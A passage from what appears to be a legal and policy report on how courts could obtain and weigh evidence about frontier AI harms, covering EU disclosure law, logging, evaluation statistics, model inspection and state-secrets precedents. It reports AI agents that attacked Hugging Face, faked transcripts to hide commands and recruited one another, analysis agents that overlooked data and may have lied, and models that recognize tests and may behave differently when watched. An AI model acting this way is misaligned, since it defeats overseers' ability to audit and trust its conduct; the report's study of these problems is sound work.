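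In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company argued that disclosure would discourage frank safety reviews, but the appeals court ordered it to hand them over. The judges reasoned that companies have many other reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. This reasoning partly applies to frontier developers, who can't find a model's faults without recording its tests, but they could still leave an engineer's advice against release out of the record. California and the European Union now require developers to document some of their risk assessments, which makes that omission harder but does not prevent it.

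### Disclosure in Europe

European courts order much less disclosure than American courts. In most EU countries, a party has to say fairly specifically which document it wants, and lawyers don't question the other side's employees before trial. English courts are closer to the American system. They usually require each side to disclose the documents that hurt its own case as well as those that help, but depositions are rare.

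The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly closes the gap. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, but a model that its developer substantially modifies after that date can count as a new product. Member countries have to write the directive into their own law, so the details will vary.

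Article 9 lets an injured person ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and must consider trade secrets and take measures to protect them. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter when the evidence is a huge file of model logs.

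Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the injured person but creates several presumptions. If the defendant does not disclose evidence that the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

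Suppose a chatbot encourages a German teenager to self-harm, and the court orders the developer to produce its evaluations of conversations with children. If the developer refuses, the court presumes under European law that the chatbot was defective, whatever the developer intended. The parents must still prove that the defect caused the injury. An American judge can impose a similar penalty, but usually after a long dispute over what evidence was lost, who lost it and why.

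The directive protects only individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it. It mainly covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and it gives nobody a way to examine a model that a developer keeps inside an American office.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Negligence claims therefore still follow each country's own rules on evidence.

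Parties to a European lawsuit can sometimes use American discovery, because a federal statute lets a judge order a person or company in the United States to provide evidence for a foreign case. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a judge may do this even if the foreign court could not have ordered the same disclosure. The German parents could therefore ask a federal judge in San Francisco for the developer's evaluations. The judge may refuse, and is more likely to do so if the developer is a defendant in the German case, because the German court can give it orders directly.

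## What would a judge need to know to decide whether safeguards were adequate?

After a developer hands over its files, a judge or jury still has to decide whether the files show that it took reasonable care. That depends on the five questions below, and the developer holds most of the records a court could use to answer them.

| Question | Records that would help | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
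| Which version of the model acted, and with what settings? | Version number, instructions, list of tools, activity logs | The developer; sometimes its customer or a cloud provider |
| What did the developer know, and when? | Alarms, incident reports, staff messages, notes from release meetings | The developer; former employees |
| What tests did it run, and what did they miss? | Test plans, full transcripts, results left out of public reports | The developer; outside evaluators |
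| What did other developers do? | Published safety policies, model reports, technical standards | Mostly public; competitors hold the rest |
| What would a better safeguard have cost and prevented? | Engineering estimates, computing bills, counts of harmless requests blocked, new tests with the safeguard on | The developer; experts can run the new tests |

### Identifying the model

An expert needs more than a product name to test a model. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. An expert who tested Grok with the previous instructions would have missed the problem.

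Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the system's exact version and settings, every input and output of each part, and every change between versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's stored memory, because an attacker's hidden instructions may disappear once the task ends.

Companies may not keep such records for long. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives six months as the minimum for logs, but a six-month minimum would still have let OpenAI delete the Tumbler Ridge shooter's June 2025 conversations before the attack the following February.

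*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. If frontier developers kept similar dossiers, a judge could quickly find out which version of a system was running on a given day.

Logs can also be wrong. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found faked commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. OpenAI copied the agents' message board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it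 out. A judge should ask whether a developer stores its logs where its agents can't change them.

### Knowledge, testing and industry practice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for this behavior before launch, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Someone harmed by the update would want the list of tests and the testers' notes, to establish what OpenAI had failed to check and what its testers had told it. Those records might not reveal the cause, since OpenAI itself could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly.

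Evidence about other developers is easier to find. METR publishes a list of its outside reviews. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, it published a similar exercise at OpenAI. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have invited such a test sooner. OpenAI could reply that one competitor's experiment does not set an industry standard. It could also point to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

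Written standards can help a jury decide what was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary guidance such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight, because American courts ask what care was reasonable, not just what was common. But much of that guidance describes how a company should organize its risk management, so a developer could follow it and still choose a weak safeguard.

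An expert can find out what a better safeguard would have prevented by running the same task many times with and without it. METR thought OpenAI's hacking filters, which were off during the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. A fairer comparison would use a precaution that left the test intact, such as better isolation or live monitoring.

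### Why repeating the event may prove little

An expert who tries to reproduce harmful behavior may fail even if the model has not changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word, and a number called the random seed determines the sequence of picks. Even with the same seed, rounding differences between computers can change a word. In a long task, one changed word can lead an agent to act quite differently.

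Suppose an agent breaks its rules in one run out of 200. An expert who repeats the task ten times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no violation. The expert therefore needs hundreds of runs, and should report how often the behavior occurs. The tests should also reproduce the agent's surroundings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another through their message board, and a test of a single agent on a clean computer would miss that behavior.

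The developer may also have retired the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype after the attack, so METR could not run it and had to rely on transcripts. A judge could order OpenAI to restore it for a supervised test. But if a developer deletes a model's weights, nobody can recreate it exactly, because another training run would produce different weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for as long as the company exists. Even with the weights, an expert would need the old software, tools and instructions to run a fair test.

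Reproducing a model's harmful behavior may not explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model can do something harmful for a benign reason, and that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behavior have mostly found benign reasons. A plaintiff in a negligence case does not have to prove why the model acted as it did, but the explanation matters more for an injunction, because the judge has to predict whether the model will do it again.

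### What an outsider can see

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send requests to a model and read its answers, and the developer decides who gets more access. That paper and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguish several levels of access.

| Access | What the expert can examine | What it could add to a case |
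|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the expert's requests, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | How the system behaves when the expert tests it |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals; the expert may also be able to retrain the model on new examples | Whether the model still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use |
| White-box | The weights, design and all internal activity | Whether the model behaves differently because it has recognized a test |
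| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data and the developer's own test results | Whether training rewarded the behavior, and what staff already knew |

Black-box tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If a chatbot won't help build a weapon, the expert can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. If a filter blocked it, the model could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who steals it or gets past the filter. A limit on how many requests the expert can send may also leave too few results for a reliable conclusion. During METR's three visits, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit tenfold, which let them analyze far more material.

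After the Hugging Face attack, METR said a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the hardest questions, investigators could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it got transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but the agreed scope did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

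### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better during a court-ordered test if it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, where the score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

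A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily act on that recognition. *SayDo* (2026) examined models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 percent when it did not. But the study found no consistent effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered refusing a dangerous instruction to pour a liquid, but poured it after concluding that the test probably required it.

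A model may also recognize a test without writing that down. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found internal signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems in a standard coding test and 16 percent of a test of destructive behavior, but in under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. Only someone with access to the model's internals could have found those signs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have altered a model's internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. The same paper notes that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

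A judge should therefore be cautious about a safe result from a test that the model could easily recognize. An unsafe result is not conclusive either, since a model may misbehave because it has inferred that a simulation has no real consequences. Records of real use, such as the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to give the New York Times, avoid this problem.

### If 3,000 attacks fail

Suppose a developer has a filter to stop its model from writing malicious software. Testers make 3,000 representative attempts to get past the filter, and it blocks them all. If the filter fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly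 the same bound.

The developer's lawyer would tell the jury that the filter had a perfect record, and could add that 0.1 percent is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

The plaintiff's lawyer would ask how often people try to get past the filter. If there are 10 million attempts a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which the developer's test could not rule out, would mean 10,000 successful attacks a day. The lawyer would then ask why the company stopped testing at 3,000 attempts. If it had run 300,000 attempts without a failure, the upper limit would fall to 100 successful attacks a day. The Hand formula favors more testing if software can generate the attempts cheaply. But lowering the limit to one successful attack a day would take 30 million attempts without a failure.

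Both lawyers are relying on the word "representative", which hides several assumptions:

- **Who is attacking.** If skilled hackers make 1 percent of real attempts, a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of theirs. Thirty failed attempts show only that the filter probably stops about nine skilled attacks out of ten.
- **How different the attempts are.** If the testers used 30 tricks and reworded each one 100 times, they may have learned little more than they would from 30 attempts.
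- **How long attackers keep trying.** At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.
- **What happens after release.** Once someone finds a method that works and publishes it, thousands of people can copy it, and the old failure rate no longer applies.

The figure also counts every failure equally, whether the model wrote a harmless prank or a program that shuts down a hospital. By the time an injured person sues, the safeguard has usually failed at least once, so the test matters mainly as evidence of whether the developer had reason to expect the failure and looked hard enough for it.

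### Experts in court

Each side normally hires its own experts to explain evidence like this, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court held that federal judges must check whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and fits the facts. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

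Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the main requirements for expert testimony. An expert's opinion must rest on enough facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these standards. California's state courts have similar rules. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions.

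Lawyers would have plenty to challenge in evaluations of frontier models, many of which are new and have no agreed error rate. Li and colleagues found that rankings of how well models recognize tests could change depending on which company's model had produced the real conversations. In METR's investigation, the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had most of the analysis done by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators caught these agents overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. Before letting an expert rely on such work, a judge would want to know how much of it a person had checked.

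*Daubert* helps a judge exclude an unreliable expert, but it is less useful when two qualified experts use sound methods and disagree. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, and can make the parties pay for one. Judges seldom appoint these experts. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so.

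A judge can also appoint a special master, who handles part of a case and reports back. A special master with a computer science degree could decide which of a developer's test records are relevant and whether a search the developer calls impossible really is. But the judge can't hand over the main issues without the parties' consent. In 1997, a federal judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to propose findings in a dispute over whether Microsoft could bundle its web browser with Windows. An appeals court ended the appointment because Microsoft had not consented.

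A technical adviser teaches the judge about the subject but usually does not testify. This is quick and informal, but if the conversations are private, neither side can correct a mistake. Some reformers would go further and create specialist tribunals.

Connecticut will try another source of expert evidence. According to Perez, between 2027 and 2030 the state may approve up to five independent organizations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Their findings will be admissible only in certain private suits over injury or property damage, not when the state enforces the law. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with weak safeguards can stay out.

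### The breast implant science panel

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that leaking silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama oversaw the federal cases. In 1996 he used Rule 706 to appoint a national panel of four scientists with expertise in epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and rheumatology. He asked them to review the research on whether implants caused these diseases.

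The panel reported about two years later, at the end of 1998, that the research did not support a link. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, reached the same conclusion in 1999. The panel's members also gave recorded testimony that lawyers could use in trials around the country. The panel's report badly weakened the disease claims, and most of the remaining ones settled or failed. The panel did not decide whether implants ruptured or caused pain and scarring, so women could still sue over those injuries.

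The panel shows that neutral scientists can answer a question that arises in thousands of cases, so that each jury doesn't have to choose between paid experts. But it reported late, when Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for more than three years. Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, moved faster with four technical advisers of his own, ruling in December 1996 that the plaintiffs' evidence of disease was inadmissible. He delayed the effect of his ruling, though, until the national panel had reported.

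A panel on frontier AI would have a harder job because much of the evidence about a frontier model is in one company's files, whereas the implant scientists could read published studies of many women. A developer could also replace its models several times in two years, so a panel would be most useful on questions that outlast any one model, such as whether a type of safety test is reliable or which precautions were standard in a given year. California law would let the judge handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco appoint experts on these questions.

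Judges may struggle to find neutral experts. Many specialists have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. In the implant litigation, plaintiffs objected to one panelist's financial dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant, but Judge Pointer refused to exclude the panel's findings.

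### How a court could inspect a model

Sometimes the experts will need to test the model itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's offices or through a special connection that exposes some of the model's internals. Lawyers' experts have inspected Toyota's source code under similar restrictions. A developer's security rules would limit what a judge could sensibly order. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, the weights of the most sensitive models would stay in isolated networks with strict limits on how much data can leave.

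Confidential computing could protect both sides. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, or enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how two parties could put encrypted data into the enclave and approve one program to use it. That program could let an expert question the model without reading its weights. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it could also hide the expert's questions from the developer, and researchers have built a prototype.

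*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how each side could check what the enclave is running. The chip uses a secret number, installed at the factory, to sign a digital fingerprint of the software. The software's source code is public, so anyone can rebuild it and see whether the fingerprints match.

A judge could combine these ideas in a procedure with five steps:

1. The judge orders the developer to preserve the model, its instructions and tools, and the original logs.
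2. A neutral expert confirms that the preserved model is the one that acted, by comparing its fingerprint with a record made before the dispute.
3. Each side gives the neutral expert its tests, and the expert fixes the number of runs and the scoring rules before anyone sees a result.
4. The tests run inside the developer's secure network, in an enclave if possible.
5. The neutral expert removes anything dangerous, such as working attack code, and gives both sides the results under a protective order.

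The greatest risk is that someone steals the model's weights, which would let a criminal or a foreign government use the model without its safeguards. Outside evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the model on the developer's network during an inspection is much less risky than sending a copy to a plaintiff's expert, because it adds a few supervised people to the employees who already work with the model.

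Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an expert can't forget a training method after reading about it. A judge can bar the expert from working for a competitor for a year or two, and can refuse access to training methods that have nothing to do with the harm. In many cases the logs and the company's own test results will be enough, without anyone seeing the internals.

The developer could also cheat by supplying a safer model or by changing the model's behavior for the inspection. Ho and Martin (2026) recall in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app, full of cars that did not exist. Ho and Martin want the courts to run a secure site where judges can try the leading models, with contracts that limit how far a company can treat judges differently from other users. Judges could learn there how models fail, but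 they would not get access to a defendant's unreleased model.

Enclaves make this kind of cheating harder but not impossible. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a computer could extract the secret keys from several leading enclave designs with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer has that access when the inspection takes place on its own premises, so the neutral expert would have to supervise the machine or supply it. The fingerprint also helps only if someone recorded it before the harm. Otherwise it shows only that the expert tested the model the developer supplied, which may not be the model that caused the injury.

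## How have courts dealt with technical work that the state keeps secret?

A judge can order a frontier developer to open its files under supervision, because a trade secret usually justifies precautions rather than a refusal to disclose. But the US government can keep a military secret out of a lawsuit altogether, even if an injured person cannot win without it. Courts have handled such secrets for decades, in disputes over bombers, stealth aircraft, nuclear weapons and power plants. Their methods differ most in which side loses when the evidence stays secret.

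### The crash report in *Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment over Georgia. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused, but offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the documents so he could check them for secrets. When it refused again, he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages.

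The government appealed and won in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), where the U.S. Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege, the government's power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, and the head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should examine the claim, but no need overrides the privilege when military secrets are really at stake. If the circumstances alone persuade the judge that the danger exists, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private.

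The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. They thought that the report might well describe the secret equipment, and that the widows should have questioned the survivors instead. The widows later settled for 75 percent of the original award.

In 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified the report. The families later argued in a petition, described by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, that mistakes by the base commander, mechanics and crew had caused the crash and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. Fisher (2008), in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, told the Senate that the report contained no military secrets.

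The families sued again, alleging that officials had defrauded the Supreme Court, and lost. Judge Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, reasoned that the Air Force may have been claiming secrecy for the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment. He also noted details that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the squadron's name and the need for a plane that could operate above 20,000 feet. Fisher replies that newspapers had reported the altitude the day after the crash, and that officials could have blacked out anything sensitive. He makes a convincing case that the widows should have had the report, but the appeals court was deciding the narrower question of whether officials had deliberately deceived the justices. It also set a very high standard of proof for reopening a 50-year-old settlement.

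### When the privilege ends a case

*The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that judges sometimes read the evidence privately when the party seeking it badly needs it. If the claim of privilege succeeds, the case may continue without the secret evidence. But a judge may dismiss the case if the plaintiff can't prove it without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defense, or if any trial would risk exposing the secret.

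In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant alleged that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's political ties. The bureau said its reason was lawful but secret. The judges read the reason in private, agreed that it gave the FBI a defense, and ended the case without showing it to the applicant.

A leak doesn't necessarily end the state secrets privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover information that already seems to be public, if the government has never confirmed it. If a newspaper published leaked test results from a classified AI model, a judge might still refuse to make the developer's staff say whether the results were real.

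### An undecided dispute over a stealth aircraft

The government was only defending itself in *Reynolds*, but in the U.S. Supreme Court case *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), it also sought money. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft called the A-12 for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the companies were almost two years late. The Navy canceled the contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted. The companies argued that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it had learned from two earlier stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A.

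To judge that argument, a court had to find out what the government knew. The government let ten members of the companies' legal team see secret material about the two aircraft, and gave four of them access to the most sensitive parts. In a March 1993 deposition, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to hear. Lawyers quoted the transcript in public court filings, and security officials took a month to notice. Another deposition in July exposed more secrets. The trial judge then stopped discovery on the subject. He thought that both sides could present a persuasive case, but that a ruling with so many facts hidden "would be a sham".

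Lower courts nevertheless considered the Navy's claim while refusing to hear the companies' defense. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, holding that if secrecy prevents judges from hearing a plausible defense, they can't enforce the claim either, so each side keeps the money it had on the day the suit began. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover a further $1.2 billion that a trial judge had once awarded them. The Court called this "rough, very rough, equity". The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, when the companies agreed to give the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

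The Court limited its rule to government contracts, and to cases in which both sides have enough evidence for a trial but too many facts are secret for a reliable judgment. It also noted that a claim of privilege can itself reveal secret information. The government kept claiming secrecy after it had shown the lawyers its files on two stealth aircraft, which suggested that it had others.

### A duty that no court could check

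Congress can require an agency to study a danger, but secrecy may make the duty unenforceable. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered weapons stores at West Loch in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. It would neither confirm nor deny that they did. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must prepare a detailed impact statement for any major project that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy made a shorter assessment, found no significant effect, and did not prepare the detailed statement. Local campaigners sued, arguing that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities.

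As a compromise, an appeals court ordered the Navy to publish a hypothetical environmental impact statement on storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that it would store any. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Congress had made publication of impact statements subject to the freedom of information law, which exempts classified material, and the justices held that a court could not create a new kind of document to get around the exemption.

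If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons there, it might have to write a statement for its own use. But the Court held that whether the Navy had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny". Even confirming that a statement existed could have revealed that the weapons were there. A year later, a federal judge in California reached the same result for another naval weapons store (*Laine v. Weinberger*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1982).

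Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan agreed with the outcome but stressed that the statute has no exception for classified projects. They wanted agencies to put secrets in an annex and publish the rest where possible. That would work for an AI system with a secret design only if the government admitted to having the system.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out without access to classified documents. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out, and allows a judge to forbid its disclosure.

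Both sides submitted scientists' written statements, some of which were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances but could not tell their clients what they had read. Morland and the editors had declined clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could publish.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren acknowledged that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly stopped publication against the possibility of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. He refused to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions. Instead, he offered mediation by five people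 with security clearances, including two weapons scientists. When the parties did not agree to it, he issued an injunction against publication.

The order did not bind other people who could work out the same design. A researcher found detailed weapons reports on the shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials' statements to the court had in effect confirmed Morland's design. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter describing how a hydrogen bomb works, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

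The six-month case had already cost the magazine $150,000, its editor told The Harvard Crimson. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, one of Warren's later opinions was classified, and the defendants could not get permission to read it.

An injunction against publishing a dangerous AI technique could fail in the same way if other researchers were close to discovering it. The government would also have no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, which Warren relied on heavily.

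### Substitutes for secrets in criminal trials

In a criminal case, the government may have to drop the charges if it withholds evidence that the accused needs for a defense. The justices in *Reynolds* explained that lawsuits against the government are different because the government chooses whom to prosecute, whereas Congress lets people sue it only on certain terms.

Some defendants exploited this by threatening to reveal secrets at trial, a tactic known as graymail. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which works roughly as follows:

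1. The judge issues a protective order, and a court security officer arranges secure storage and helps the defense lawyers get clearances.
2. Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defense present, to let them remove secrets from the files they hand over, or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts.
3. The defense tells the court and the prosecutors which classified information it expects to reveal.
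4. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General requests one, which of that information the defense may use.
5. Prosecutors can offer a substitute, which the judge accepts only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defense.
6. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still forbids disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges, but can instead drop some of them or decide a particular issue against the government.

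Suppose an engineer is on trial for giving a classified AI model to a foreign company. The engineer says a supervisor approved the transfer in a memo, which also describes the model's military uses. Prosecutors could admit to the jury that the supervisor approved the transfer, and the memo could stay secret.

Judges sometimes dismiss cases under the Act. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of lying to investigators about a secret operation to supply Nicaraguan rebels. In 1989 a judge found the government's proposed substitutes for secret information inadequate, the Attorney General refused to release the information itself, and the judge dismissed the case.

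The Act doesn't cover civil suits, so it would not have helped the widows in *Reynolds*. Fisher supported a 2008 Senate bill that would have let judges see disputed evidence in civil cases and provided for similar substitutes, but Congress did not pass it.

### A secret court with outside advisers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may monitor suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The Chief Justice selects its 11 judges from among ordinary federal judges. They read the classified evidence, usually hear only from the government, and do not notify the target.

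A judge who hears only from the government depends on its honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four applications. Page did not know about the applications, so he could not point out the mistakes.

Since 2015, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has normally had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The advisers have security clearances, and the court can choose people with technical expertise. In 2018, advisers argued that the FBI should record which of its database searches concerned Americans and write down its reasons for looking at the results. The judge largely agreed, a higher court upheld the ruling on record-keeping, and the FBI changed its procedures.

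The advisers can therefore change how an agency works. But the court appoints them mainly for legal questions, and they rely on the files they receive, so they might not have caught the errors in the Page applications. A court that reviewed classified AI systems would need advisers who could run their own tests.

### Closed hearings in Britain

British judges have long been able to exclude secret evidence from a trial, in which case neither side can use it. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued the British government over its alleged part in their mistreatment. The government wanted to show its secret evidence to the judge but not to the detainees. The UK Supreme Court held that judges could not allow this in an ordinary damages claim without Parliament's permission. Parliament gave that permission in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

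The Act lets a judge allow closed hearings in a civil case if open disclosure would damage national security and a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The government shows the evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the excluded party's interests. The judge must consider giving that party a summary of the evidence, and usually writes both a public judgment and a secret one.

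Once special advocates have read the secret material, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the excluded party. If the secret evidence places a claimant at a meeting on a certain day, the special advocate may be unable to ask the claimant where they were that day. Most special advocates opposed extending the system to ordinary civil cases, largely for this reason.

The widows in *Reynolds* would probably have done better under this system, because a judge and an independent lawyer would have read the accident report and could have challenged the Air Force's account of it. But closed hearings can help a government win with evidence that the other side never sees. The American privilege usually prevents this, because the government can't use the secret evidence at trial either.

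### Secrets in nuclear licensing

American nuclear plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and people whom a plant could harm can ask for a hearing. A panel, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, hears the case. Details of a plant's defenses are often "safeguards information", which is unclassified but legally protected. The commission's rules let opponents read it if they need it for the case, pass a background check and promise not to disclose it.

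The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace have opposed California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant since the 1970s. Around 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board let the group's lawyers and a qualified expert study parts of the plant's security plan under a protective order. Two later decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, show the limits of such access.

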